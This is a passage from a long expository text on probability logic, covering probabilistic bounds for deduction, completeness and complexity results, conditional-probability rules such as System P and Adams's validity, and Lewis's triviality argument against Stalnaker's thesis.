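2. A → B is equivalent to the negation of "A and not B", so P(A and not B) = 1 − P(A → B).
3. Therefore P(A and B) = P(A) + P(A → B) − 1, which is 0.7 in the example.
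4. By the third axiom again, P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). The last term is not negative, so P(B) ≥ 0.7.

Fagin and his co-authors proved that the system is complete, meaning that one can derive every statement of the language that is true under all probability functions, so ⊢ and ⊨ agree, as in classical logic. They also gave a complete system for a more general case that corresponds to Shafer's belief functions.

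Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) showed in *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* that no finite set of axioms captures the logic of a language that can compare two probabilities but not add them. If the language can also add them, a finite set is enough.

A finite derivation can also use only finitely many premises. The infinite list P(A) ≤ 1/2, P(A) ≤ 1/3, P(A) ≤ 1/4 and so on implies P(A) = 0, but no finite part of it does. Doder, Marinković and colleagues (2010), in *A Logic with Conditional Probability Operators*, therefore added a rule with infinitely many premises, which concludes that a quantity is at least 0 if it is at least −1/n for every n. With this rule, their system is complete for infinite sets of premises too. The system also handles sums and comparisons of conditional probabilities, and sets P(A|B) to 0 when P(B) = 0 so that the expression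 always has a value.

Comparing conditional probabilities requires more than linear inequalities. To state that B is at least as probable given A as D is given C, we have to write

```
P(A and B) × P(C)  ≥  P(C and D) × P(A)
```

and both sides multiply unknowns. This is why Pinference accepts a comparison only when the two conditions are the same. Multiplication changes the nature of the solutions as well. If a set of linear premises with rational numbers has a solution, it has one in which every weight is a fraction. But in an example from Ibeling and colleagues, "A and B" is as probable as its negation, and A given B is as probable as B. Then P(A and B) is 1/2 and also equals P(B)², so P(B) must be 1/√2, which is not a fraction.

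A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If we know that P(A) is 0.9, this becomes P(A and B) = 0.9 × P(B), a linear equation that we can add to the premises. If we know neither probability, the equation contains a product of two unknowns, so the linear language cannot express it.

### Why checking consistency is hard

A problem is in the class NP if one can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves all cases of them quickly. The standard example is deciding whether some truth assignment makes a given formula true. Deciding whether a set of probability statements is consistent is at least as hard, because the single premise P(formula) = 1 is consistent exactly when such an assignment exists.

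Fagin and his co-authors proved that the problem is also NP-complete, even though fifty basic propositions have about 10¹⁵ truth assignments, far too many to list with their weights. Their proof relies on a fact about linear equations, which *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) uses for a richer logic. If r premises have a solution, they have one in which at most r + 1 truth assignments have nonzero weight. In the modus ponens table, which has two premises, the lowest and highest solutions each use three of the four cases. With fifty propositions and ten premises, eleven assignments and their weights are enough to demonstrate consistency, but finding them is difficult.

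If the language allows products of probabilities, the problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) recounts how Fagin and his co-authors could only place this problem between NP and the larger class PSPACE, and how later work identified its exact class, ∃R. Most researchers expect ∃R to be harder than NP. Ibeling and colleagues found that the problem has the same complexity even when the language can state only equality and independence.

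Knowing that the premises are consistent, as people do when they take them from actual data, does not make the bounds easier to compute. Kaski and colleagues proved this in 2026, even for premises that each concern only one or two events. Their proof for the lower bound uses a graph-colouring problem already known to be hard. The connection can be seen with five events arranged in a ring, each with probability 0.2, where neighbours never occur together. At most two can occur at once. The expected number that occur is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the probability that at least one occurs must be at least 1/2. When there are many events and the pattern of exclusions is irregular, nobody knows a quick way to work out how far the events can overlap.

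The problem is difficult when any proposition may interact with any other. Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) showed in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that a linear program of manageable size is enough when the propositions interact in a tree-like way. For example, in a chain of fifty propositions where each premise involves only two neighbours, we need four weights for each of the 49 neighbouring pairs, instead of 10¹⁵ weights. We also require adjoining pairs to give the proposition they share the same probability. The result does not extend to premises that contain products of probabilities.

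Other recent work also exploits structure. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) constructs the best bounds for compound events from the probabilities of their components. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) presents a solver for the related problem of choosing truth values to meet certain probability thresholds when the probability distribution is known. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on each probability as it searches, and abandons a branch as soon as the bounds show that it cannot meet the thresholds.

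### How much the bounds can establish

The common complaint about this approach is that the bounds soon become too wide to be useful. Nilsson himself observed in one of his examples that they "loosen markedly" as the premises become less certain. They also loosen as the number of premises grows. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so by Boole's inequality the probability that it is false can be as high as the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. Suppose each of n premises has probability 0.99, and the conclusion is that they are all true:

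| Number of premises | Lowest | Highest | If the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

When an argument has a hundred premises, each nearly certain, we know almost nothing about the conclusion. Pollock makes a similar complaint in *Probable Probabilities* about combining two pieces of evidence. The bounds there can be 0 and 1 from the start, and he writes that the probability calculus is then "of no help".

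Yet both ends of the interval in the last row occur in ordinary situations. If the premises are "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on, in a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, the conclusion is certainly false. If the premises are a hundred entries in a database that is either entirely correct or entirely corrupt, the conclusion has probability 0.99. Each premise has probability 0.99 in both situations, so no method that uses only the premises' probabilities can tell the situations apart. Maximum entropy gives 0.37 in both, which is wrong in both. The interval is wide because the premises' probabilities don't determine the conclusion's probability, and a single number would hide this.

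Nilsson regarded the width of the interval as a measure of ignorance. Good evidence that a treatment works in half of all cases justifies a probability of 1/2, while having no evidence about the treatment leaves the whole interval from 0 to 1. Shafer thought a single probability could not express this distinction.

The complaint is still right that the linear method cannot use everything we may know about how the premises are related. It can use independence for the hundred premises in the table, because their exact probabilities are known and independence then amounts to a linear equation, which narrows the interval to 0.37. But suppose we know only that each premise has a probability of at least 0.99. Independence still guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 0.37, but it is no longer a linear constraint, so the method gives a lower bound of 0. Tighter bounds would require a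 richer language, which makes the calculations much harder. When we don't know how the premises are related, the method at least shows what information is missing. In the modus ponens example it is P(B|not A), and in the Monty Hall problem it is the host's habits. We don't need the missing number if every value in the interval supports the same decision, as it does for the player deciding whether to switch doors. Otherwise, someone has to find the number or assume one.

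## Which rules of deduction hold for conditional probabilities

Nilsson attached probabilities to single propositions, and his "if" was the material conditional. People usually know conditional probabilities instead. A doctor may know that 90% of patients with a certain rash have measles, so that P(measles|rash) = 0.9. Some rules of deduction still hold when an entailment such as "rash ⊢ measles" is weakened to a conditional probability like this one, though certainty is lost at each step. Others fail completely, including two that deduction uses all the time, adding a premise and chaining one implication to the next.

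Gilio (2000), in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, and Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006), in *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*, worked out exact bounds for many rules. If every premise has probability 0.9, the conclusion's probability can lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | B given A; A | B | 0.81 to 0.91 |
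| Modus tollens | B given A; not B | not A | 0.89 to 1 |
| And | B given A; C given A | B and C, given A | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Or | C given A; C given B | C, given A or B | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Cut | B given A; C given A and B | C given A | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Cautious monotonicity | B given A; C given A | C given A and B | 0.89 to 1 |
| Adding a premise | B given A | B given A and C | 0 to 1 |
| Chaining | B given A; C given B | C given A | 0 to 1 |
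| Contraposition | B given A | not A given not B | 0 to 1 |

### Modus ponens and modus tollens

The bounds for modus ponens come from splitting B into the cases where A is true and the cases where A is false:

```
P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)
```

Let P(A) = a and P(B|A) = b. Then P(B) = ab + P(B|not A)(1 − a). The premises don't determine P(B|not A), so the second term can be anything from 0 to 1 − a, and P(B) lies between ab and ab + 1 − a. For example, if the probability of rain is 0.8 and the organizers cancel a match with probability 0.9 when it rains, the overall probability that they cancel is between 0.72 and 0.92.

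Modus tollens relies on the inequality P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(B). If P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.1, then P(A) is at most 1/9, so P(not A) is at least 8/9.

The same inequality can also limit the probability of the conclusion in affirming the consequent, the invalid step from "if A then B" and B to A. If 90% of measles patients have a rash and 30% of all patients have one, then at most a third of all patients have measles. Pfeifer and Kleiter call a rule probabilistically informative if its premises can narrow the range of the conclusion's probability, and they distinguish this property from validity. As the premises of modus ponens or modus tollens approach certainty, so does the conclusion. But in affirming the consequent, P(A) can be anything from 0 to 1 even when P(B|A) and P(B) are both 1.

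### Three rules that fail

Imagine an aviary with 100 birds, of which 98 can fly and 2 are penguins. We pick one at random.

- Adding a premise: a bird flies with probability 0.98, but a bird that is a penguin flies with probability 0.
- Chaining: a penguin is a bird with probability 1, and a bird flies with probability 0.98, but a penguin flies with probability 0.
- Contraposition: a bird is something other than a penguin with probability 0.98, but a penguin is something other than a bird with probability 0.

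In a larger aviary with the same two penguins, the premises can have probabilities as close to 1 as we like while the conclusions still have probability 0. The rules hold again only when the premises have probability exactly 1. If a bird is certain to fly, and the probability that a bird is a penguin is above zero, then a penguin is certain to fly too.

If A ⊢ B, then B is true in every case where A is true, and therefore in every subset of those cases. If P(B|A) = 0.98, B can be false in some cases where A is true, and these exceptions may all fall in the small subset we condition on next.

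All three rules give informative bounds for the material conditional. But in the aviary, "penguin → flies" has probability 0.98 because it is true of the 98 birds that are not penguins, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether penguins fly. Pfeifer and Kleiter say that conditional probability has the advantage of blocking all three inferences, and they seem to be right.

Modus tollens holds for conditional probabilities, but contraposition fails. In classical logic, contraposition follows from modus tollens by the deduction theorem, which says that if "not A" follows from some premises together with "not B", then "if not B, then not A" follows from those premises alone. Gilio, Over and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* that this theorem does not hold in general for conditional probabilities, although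 they prove restricted versions of it.

Suppose a detective is 99% sure that the butler or the gardener did it. If it is also highly probable that the butler didn't do it, then it is highly probable that the gardener did. But the 99% may come entirely from evidence that the butler did it, and then the probability that the gardener did it, given that the butler did not, may be 0.

In *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams (1965) had already observed that classical logic is unsafe when the conclusion is a conditional whose "if" clause would make us withdraw one of the premises if we learned it was true. For example, a detective who learned that the butler was innocent would no longer be sure that the butler or the gardener did it.

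### Safer ways to chain and to add premises

In its simplest form, from X ⊢ A and A ⊢ B to X ⊢ B, the cut rule of the sequent calculus is plain chaining, so it cannot hold for conditional probabilities. The version that survives keeps the original premise in the second step:

```
P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A and not B)
```

This is the calculation for modus ponens, with A as background information throughout. If P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(C|A and B) = 0.9, the first product is 0.81 and the second is between 0 and 0.1, so P(C|A) is between 0.81 and 0.91. In the aviary, this rule requires the probability that something flies given that it is a penguin and a bird. That probability is 0, so the rule does not lead to the conclusion that penguins fly. In deduction the two versions of cut are interchangeable, because we can always add the missing premise.

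Cautious monotonicity allows us to add a premise B to A if B is itself probable given A. Let P(C|A) = x and P(B|A) = y. Among the A cases, C fails in a share of 1 − x. Even if all these failures are cases where B is true, they make up at most (1 − x)/y of the cases where A and B are both true. Hence

```
P(C|A and B)  ≥  (x + y − 1)/y
```

whenever x + y is at least 1. The guarantee weakens gradually as the added premise becomes rarer. If ten of the 100 birds are red, then at most two of those ten cannot fly, so a red bird flies with a probability of at least 0.8. With only two red birds there would be no guarantee at all, and for the two penguins the worst case is the actual one.

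The rule for "or" covers reasoning by cases, and its conclusion can be less probable than either premise. Suppose there are eleven equally probable cases. A, B and C are all true in nine of them, only A is true in one, and only B is true in one. Then P(C|A) and P(C|B) are both 9/10, but P(C|A or B) is 9/11, because both exceptions now count and the nine shared cases count only once. In general, P(C|A or B) is at least xy/(x + y − xy), where x is P(C|A) and y is P(C|B).

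### Combining evidence

Hailperin proved that the probabilities of a hypothesis H given each of two pieces of evidence separately may not constrain its probability given both. For example, if P(H|E₁) = 0.7 and P(H|E₂) = 0.8, then P(H|E₁ and E₂) can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose 100 patients have one symptom, and 70 of them have a certain disease. Another 100 patients have a second symptom, and 80 of them have the disease. Ten patients belong to both groups. All ten could have the disease, or none of them could. The two symptoms together might, for instance, point to a different disease.

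More information about how the symptoms are related narrows the range. If 90% of the patients with the first symptom also have the second, cautious monotonicity guarantees a probability of at least 0.67. We get a single number if we assume that the symptoms are independent among the ill and also among the healthy. By Bayes's rule, we then multiply the odds given each symptom and divide by the prior odds. The result depends heavily on the prior:

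| Prior probability of the disease | Probability given both symptoms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 |

In the last row, each symptom is evidence against the disease. One lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the other lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, and the two together lower it further. Two people who know only the 0.7 and the 0.8 cannot tell whether the symptoms are evidence for or against the disease.

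### Adams's standard of validity

Since some fallacies are informative too, we need another way to decide which rules are valid. Adams called an inference valid if we can make the conclusion as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, whenever each premise has a probability above 1 − δ, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Here, "if A then B" has the probability P(B|A).

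The rule for "and" meets this standard. For example, if both premises have probabilities above 0.995, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.99. Chaining does not meet it, because however small we make δ, a large enough aviary can satisfy the premises even though none of its penguins fly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives an equivalent standard that Adams used in later work. The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, and an inference is valid if the conclusion's uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With cut, for example, two premises with probability 0.9 each have a total uncertainty of 0.2, and the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.19. If an argument contains only ordinary propositions, with the material conditional as its "if", Adams's standard agrees exactly with classical validity. Suppes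 proved the sum bound for these arguments in 1966, according to the encyclopedia.

A thousand premises, each with probability 0.999, have a total uncertainty of 1, as do a hundred with probability 0.99, so they guarantee nothing about the conclusion. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, proved that the conclusion can then have probability 0 if the premises are consistent and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Any guarantee therefore requires either fewer than 1/ε premises with uncertainty ε each or some redundancy in the reasoning.

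Adams and Levine illustrate redundancy with a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 report that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the 1,000 reports, but one wrong report can make it false. "At least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. Their refined bound divides each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group of premises that contains it and whose removal would break the argument, and adds the results. For the weaker conclusion, that size is 30, so if each report has an uncertainty of 0.001, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.001/30, or about 0.02. Its probability is therefore at least about 0.98, while the exact conclusion has no guarantee. The bound does not assume that errors are independent, so it holds even if one careless interviewer recorded many of the answers.

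### System P

Computer scientists arrived at the same set of rules while studying nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can make us withdraw a conclusion. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, wrote A |~ B for "if A, then normally B". Their System P contains no numbers, only these rules:

- A |~ A always holds.
- We may replace A in A |~ C by any logically equivalent proposition.
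- From A |~ B we may infer A |~ C if B logically implies C.
- The rules for "and", "or" and cautious monotonicity hold.

Cut follows from these rules. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor noted that Adams had considered this system. System P can derive exactly those inferences between simple conditionals that are valid by Adams's standard. So ⊢ and ⊨ agree here, as they do in classical logic, even though System P lacks the rules for adding premises, chaining and contraposition.

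A derivation in System P can carry probabilities along. Pfeifer and Kleiter demonstrated this with the rule for "and", which they derived from cut and cautious monotonicity. With both premises at 0.9, it goes as follows:

1. The premises are P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(C|A) = 0.9.
2. By cautious monotonicity, P(C|A and B) is at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
3. Given A, B and C together, "B and C" is certain. By cut with step 2, P(B and C|A and B) is at least 0.89.
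4. By cut with P(B|A) = 0.9, P(B and C|A) is at least 0.8.

If we delete the numbers, we are left with a proof in System P. In this example the final bound is also the best possible, but that is not always so. Gilio applied the rules to a party that Linda and Steve may attend. If Linda goes, Steve goes too with a probability of at least 0.8. If Steve goes, Linda goes too with a probability of at least 0.95. If both go, the party is quiet with a probability of at least 0.9. By the cut rule, the probability of a quiet party is at least 0.72 given that Linda goes, and at least 0.855 given that Steve goes. The rule for "or" then gives a probability of at least 0.64 that the party is quiet given that at least one of them goes.

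The premises guarantee more than that. If Linda and Steve attend 100 parties together, 90 of them quiet, then Linda goes to at most 25 parties without Steve, and Steve to at most about 5 without Linda. Even if all of these are noisy, 90 out of 130 parties are quiet, which is 0.69. The derivation gives a weaker bound because its last step uses only the 0.72 and the 0.855, and not how often Linda and Steve go together. Linear programming avoids this loss by using all the premises at once.

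When A has probability zero, the ratio that defines P(B|A) has no value. Adams set P(B|A) to 1 in this case. Gilio objected that P(not B|A) is then also 1, although the two should add up to 1. Following de Finetti, he treated conditional probability as basic and required only that the corresponding bets be coherent.

We can therefore test validity at exact certainty. Consistent premises entail "if A then B" when it is incoherent to give probability 1 to all the premises and also to "if A then not B". Chaining fails this test, as it should, because we can coherently be certain that a penguin is a bird, that a bird flies and that a penguin doesn't fly, as long as the probability that a bird is a penguin is zero.

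### Proof systems with probabilities in the formulas

Other logicians have included probabilities in the formulas. In *Inference Rules for Probability Logic*, Boričić (2016) wrote A[a, b] for "the probability of A is between a and b" and gave rules for introducing and removing each connective. The system is a form of natural deduction, which relies on such rules more than on axioms. Its "if" is the material conditional, and every theorem of classical logic is an axiom with the interval [1, 1].

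A short derivation shows how the rules work. Suppose A and B are logically equivalent, and we have A[0.6, 0.7].

1. Since A → B and B → A are classical theorems, (A → B)[1, 1] and (B → A)[1, 1] are axioms.
2. From A[0.6, 0.7] and (A → B)[1, 1], modus ponens gives B[0.6, 1].
3. From A[0.6, 0.7] and (B → A)[1, 1], modus tollens gives B[0, 0.7].
4. The probability of B lies in both intervals, so we have B[0.6, 0.7].

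Jaynes assumed that equivalent propositions are equally plausible, and Fagin and his co-authors needed an axiom for it. Boričić derived it, but had to assume all the theorems of classical logic.

Soundness here means that if some probability function satisfies all the hypotheses, they don't lead to a contradiction, such as A[0.1, 0.2] together with A[0.5, 0.6]. Completeness means that, conversely, if the hypotheses don't lead to a contradiction, some probability function satisfies them all. Boričić proved both for probabilities from a fixed finite list, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. One of the rules, which depends on the list being finite, is that the hypotheses are contradictory if every value on the list leads to a contradiction when assigned to A.

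*Sequent calculus for classical logic probabilized* (Boričić, 2019) attaches the interval to the sequent instead, giving lower and upper bounds on the probability that X ⊢ A is true. Researchers can add empirically established sequents as axioms and derive others from them. This calculus is also sound and complete.

The calculus assigns each sequent A ⊢ B the probability of the corresponding material conditional, although the notation seems to treat P(B|A) = 0.9 like A ⊢ B. Chaining two sequents with probability 0.9 therefore gives a conclusion with probability at least 0.8, and "penguin ⊢ flies" has probability 0.98 in the aviary. The calculus can keep the structural rules of deduction because it does not use conditional probabilities.

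*Probability and natural deduction* (Boričić Joksimović, Ikodinović and Stojanović, 2024) presents a system whose statements have the form A^r, B^s ⊢ C^t, meaning that if A has a probability of at least r, and B of at least s, then C has a probability of at least t. The bound for modus ponens with the material conditional becomes A^0.9, (A → B)^0.8 ⊢ B^0.7. The system is sound, and complete in the same sense as that of Fagin and his co-authors. As with Nilsson's bounds, the step from premises to conclusion is certain even though the propositions are not.

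### Plausible reasoning without numbers

Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, uses no probabilities and works with statements that are likely, meaning more likely true than false. Billington uses lotteries to show why two rules of System P fail in this logic. The rule for "and" fails because, if one of three tickets wins, "ticket 1 loses" and "ticket 2 loses" are both likely, but together they mean that ticket 3 wins, which is unlikely.

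The rule for "or" fails in a lottery with seven tickets. If neither 1 nor 2 wins, the winner is probably 5, 6 or 7 (probability 3/5). The same is true if neither 3 nor 4 wins. But at least one of these two conditions always holds, so the probability of 5, 6 or 7 given that at least one holds is the overall probability, 3/7.

Both examples reach Gilio's lower bounds. Two premises with probability 2/3 guarantee a probability of only 1/3 for their conjunction, and two with probability 3/5 guarantee only 3/7 for the result of the rule for "or". The two rules are safe for a few premises that are close to certain, which is how Adams read "if", and unsafe for premises that are only more likely than not. So Billington and System P do not really contradict each other.

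In Billington's logic, a rule such as "cephalopods usually have no external shell" supports its conclusion unless there is undefeated evidence against that conclusion. If we know only that Nancy is a cephalopod, we conclude that she probably has no shell. If we then learn that she is a nautilus, we withdraw the conclusion, because nautiluses have shells.

Billington defines several proof algorithms, which form five levels of confidence, because the amount of contrary evidence that should block a conclusion depends on how serious a mistake would be. The strictest uses only facts. Billington compares choosing among the other levels to choosing between "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases and the "balance of probabilities" in civil ones. Suppose some evidence supports a claim, and the only evidence against it comes from a witness, with equal evidence for and against the witness's reliability.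 A cautious algorithm does not accept the claim, but a less cautious one does.

This approach allows conclusions that probability bounds may not support. In Billington's logic, we can infer from "birds usually fly", with no evidence to the contrary, that a red bird probably flies. This does not follow in System P, and unless we know how common red birds are, the probability that a red bird flies can be anything from 0 to 1. People make such inferences constantly and are mostly right, so a logic of everyday reasoning needs to allow them.

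But Billington's logic also allows chaining by default. Suppose a number is drawn at random from 1 to 5. If it is at most 4, it is usually 2, 3 or 4 (probability 3/4). If it is 2, 3 or 4, it is usually at least 3 (probability 2/3). Yet a number that is at most 4 has only a 1/2 probability of being at least 3. To stop the inference, Billington adds a "warning rule", which blocks a conclusion without supporting its opposite. Someone has to notice the risk and write that rule, whereas anyone who knows the exact bounds can see that probabilities of 3/4 and 2/3 for the two steps don't limit the probability of the conclusion.

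## Whether "if A then B" can be a proposition with probability P(B|A)

Mathematicians prove "if A, then B" by supposing A and deriving B, as the deduction theorem allows in classical logic. With no other premises, we can derive B from A exactly when we can prove A → B. This lets us express a relation between two propositions as a single proposition, which we can negate, combine with others or use as a premise.

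The statement P(B|A) = 1/3 only assigns a number to a pair of propositions, A and B. The question is whether a third proposition, "if A then B", has that number as its probability. If so, the ordinary rules of probability would also apply to its negation and to every compound that contains it.

### Two candidates

For a fair die, the material conditional "even → six" is true if the result is 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3. But P(six|even) is only 1/3. More generally, if P(A) = x and P(B|A) = y, then A → B has probability 1 − x + xy (Norman 2014, *Probability Distinguishes Different Types of Conditional Statements*). This exceeds y by (1 − x)(1 − y), so the two probabilities are equal only if A is certain or B is certain given A. When A is improbable, the difference can be large, as with "penguin → flies" in the aviary.

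In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a different proposition for "if A then B". It is true when B is true in the nearest case where A is true, meaning the one most like the actual case. If A is actually true, the nearest case is the actual one. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) lists the conditions that the choice of nearest case must satisfy, including that only one case can be nearest. Without that condition, we get David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals, which are statements such as "if it had rained, the match would have stopped".

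Stalnaker's thesis is that the probability of the proposition "if A then B" equals P(B|A) whenever P(A) is above zero. *Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic* (2026) explains that Stalnaker needed a proposition, not just a sentence, because he wanted to use conditionals in decision theory, which should apply to any rational agent, including one without a language.

People's judgements fit the thesis quite well. *Probability Logic, Inferentialism, and Rationality* (Over, Gilio and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which participants judge how probable a conditional is. Most answer with P(B|A), even when B is just as probable without A. The exceptions are conditionals about unrelated matters, such as "if Mark is wearing socks, his television will work". Some theorists conclude that "if A then B" is acceptable only when we can infer B from A but not from "not A". Over and colleagues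 reply that a teacher can sensibly predict that a good student will pass if she revises and also that she will pass if she doesn't. They argue that the socks example is strange because it mixes unrelated topics, which seems the better explanation.

The die example also gives the thesis some initial support. Suppose the nearest even results to 1, 3 and 5 are 2, 4 and 6. Then "if even, then six" is true when the result is 5 or 6, so its probability is 1/3, as the thesis requires. But the idea of nearness doesn't guarantee this. If the nearest even result to 5 is 4 instead, the conditional is true only when the result is 6, and its probability is 1/6.

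### Lewis's proof

In *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), Lewis proved that the truth conditions of conditionals do not guarantee that they go with conditional probabilities. He wrote that such a guarantee would be the nicest explanation of why they seem to. Here A > B means the proposition "if A then B", and we assume that "A and B" and "A and not B" both have probabilities above zero.

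1. B is either true or false, so P(A > B) = P(B) × P(A > B|B) + P(not B) × P(A > B|not B). This assumes that A > B is an ordinary proposition, which we can combine with B.
2. If someone learns B and nothing else, the new probability of A > B is P(A > B|B). This assumes that people should learn by conditioning, and that it works for A > B as for any other proposition.
3. The thesis also holds after B has become certain, so the new probability of A > B equals the new probability of B given A, which is P(B|A and B) = 1. This assumes that the thesis holds for every reasonable probability function, with A > B standing for the same proposition each time.
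4. On the same assumptions, P(A > B|not B) = P(B|A and not B) = 0.
5. Therefore P(A > B) = P(B) × 1 + P(not B) × 0 = P(B). By the thesis, P(A > B) is also P(B|A), so P(B|A) = P(B).

For the die, this would make P(six|even) equal to P(six), or 1/3 equal to 1/6. More generally, suppose there are three exclusive possibilities with probabilities above zero. Let A be "the first or the second" and B "the first". Then P(B|A) is P(B) divided by P(A), which is less than 1, so P(B|A) is greater than P(B). Stalnaker's thesis can therefore hold only in trivial problems with at most two such possibilities, which is why philosophers call this a triviality result. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis later extended the argument to close some loopholes.

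Suppose that, when a fair die is rolled, "if even, then six" has probability 1/3 and is certain once we know that the result is a six. By step 1, 1/3 = 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × q, so its probability given "not a six" must be q = 1/5. The proposition "5 or 6", for instance, has these probabilities. But someone who learns that the result is not a six should give no credence to "if even, then six". Anyone who keeps the thesis must either explain why the 1/5 is not a problem or reject the equation that leads to it.

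One reply is that the sentence expresses different propositions before and after we learn something. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* calls such appeals to context a well-known strategy, but finds them implausible for the linguist Angelika Kratzer's analysis, on which "if" narrows the cases that another word, such as "probably", applies to. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects instead that Lewis's argument sets too strict a standard for a rational requirement, since the thesis would have to hold through every change in a reasoner's probabilities. Lewis himself later gave up such a strict standard in other contexts.

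### Counting the available probabilities

Another argument against the thesis uses only one probability function, so neither reply applies to it. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, green or blue. There are eight propositions about its colour, including the impossible one and the certain one, and each has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But P(red|red or green) is 1/2. None of the eight propositions has that probability, so none can be "if it is red or green, it is red".

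Adding a coin toss gives six equally likely cases and a proposition with probability 1/2. But the probability of one case given that another is false is then 1/5, and no proposition about the six cases has that probability. With n cases the same problem arises for 1/(n − 1), so adding finitely many cases never solves it.

Philosophers associate this argument with Alan Hájek. In *Triviality Pursuit*, he adds a further triviality result and notes that the thesis has been revived several times after its supposed refutations. The counting argument shows that any revival must either provide infinitely many cases or treat "if A then B" as something other than an ordinary proposition.

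### No truth value, or a third one

Adams went further and denied that conditionals have truth values. On his view, P(B|A) measures how acceptable "if A then B" is, not how likely it is to be true. Step 1 of Lewis's proof then makes no sense, because "(if A then B) and B" has no probability. Adams's rules of inference still work, since their premises and conclusions are whole conditionals. But they don't cover compounds of conditionals, which people often use, as in "if it's sunny we'll go to the beach, and if it rains we'll go to the museum".

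De Finetti compared a conditional to a bet that is called off if its condition is not met. If A is true, "if A then B" is true or false depending on B, and if A is false, the conditional is void. Suppose we pay v for a ticket that is worth 1 if A and B are both true and 0 if A is true and B false, and we get our money back if A is false. The bet is fair if our expected gain is zero:

```
0 = P(A and B) × (1 − v) + P(A and not B) × (0 − v) + P(not A) × (v − v)
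```

Solving for v gives P(A and B)/P(A), which is P(B|A). This is also the probability that the conditional is true, given that it is either true or false. The counting argument also fails once a conditional can be void. "If the ball is red or green, it is red" is true in one case, false in another and void in the third, so its probability is 1/2.

This approach has to give up the law used in step 1. "If even, then six" has probability 1 given a six and 0 given any other result, as it should. The average of these values, weighted by the probabilities of "six" and "not a six", is 1/6, but the conditional itself has probability 1/3. The two differ because the void cases, the odd results, all belong to "not a six".

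Three truth values also cause trouble when we join conditionals with "and". De Finetti's "and" is true only if both parts are true, and false if either part is false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2026 that "C if A, and D if not A" could never be true, since one of its parts is always void. Yet many sentences of this form surely are true. Paul Égré, Lorenzo Rossi and Jan Sprenger had tentatively suggested letting "and" ignore a void part if the other part is true. But a tautology is always true, so joining one to "C if A" would make the whole sentence true whenever A is false. "Either it rains or it doesn't, and if the result is even, it is a six" would then have probability 2/3, like the material conditional. Schwarz concluded that a three-valued theory seems to get one of these two kinds of sentence wrong.

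### Numbers in place of "void"

*On trivalent logics, probabilistic weak deduction theorems, and a general import-export principle* (Gilio, Over and colleagues, 2024) uses an approach that Angelo Gilio and Giuseppe Sanfilippo developed from de Finetti's bet. This approach replaces "void" with the amount we get back when A is false. A conditional is then a quantity that equals 1 if A and B are true, 0 if A is true and B is false, and P(B|A) if A is false. The expected value of "if even, then six" is 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3.

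The conjunction of two conditionals can have up to five values. It is 1 if both are true and 0 if either is false. If one is true and the other void, its value is the probability of the void one. If both are void, its value is its own expected value, as when we get our money back on a bet. Take "if even, then six, and if odd, then one":

| Result | De Finetti's "and" | "And" that ignores a void part | Gilio and Sanfilippo |
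|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | void | true | 1/3 |
| 2 or 4 | false | false | 0 |
| 1 | void | true | 1/3 |
| 3 or 5 | false | false | 0 |
| Probability or expected value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

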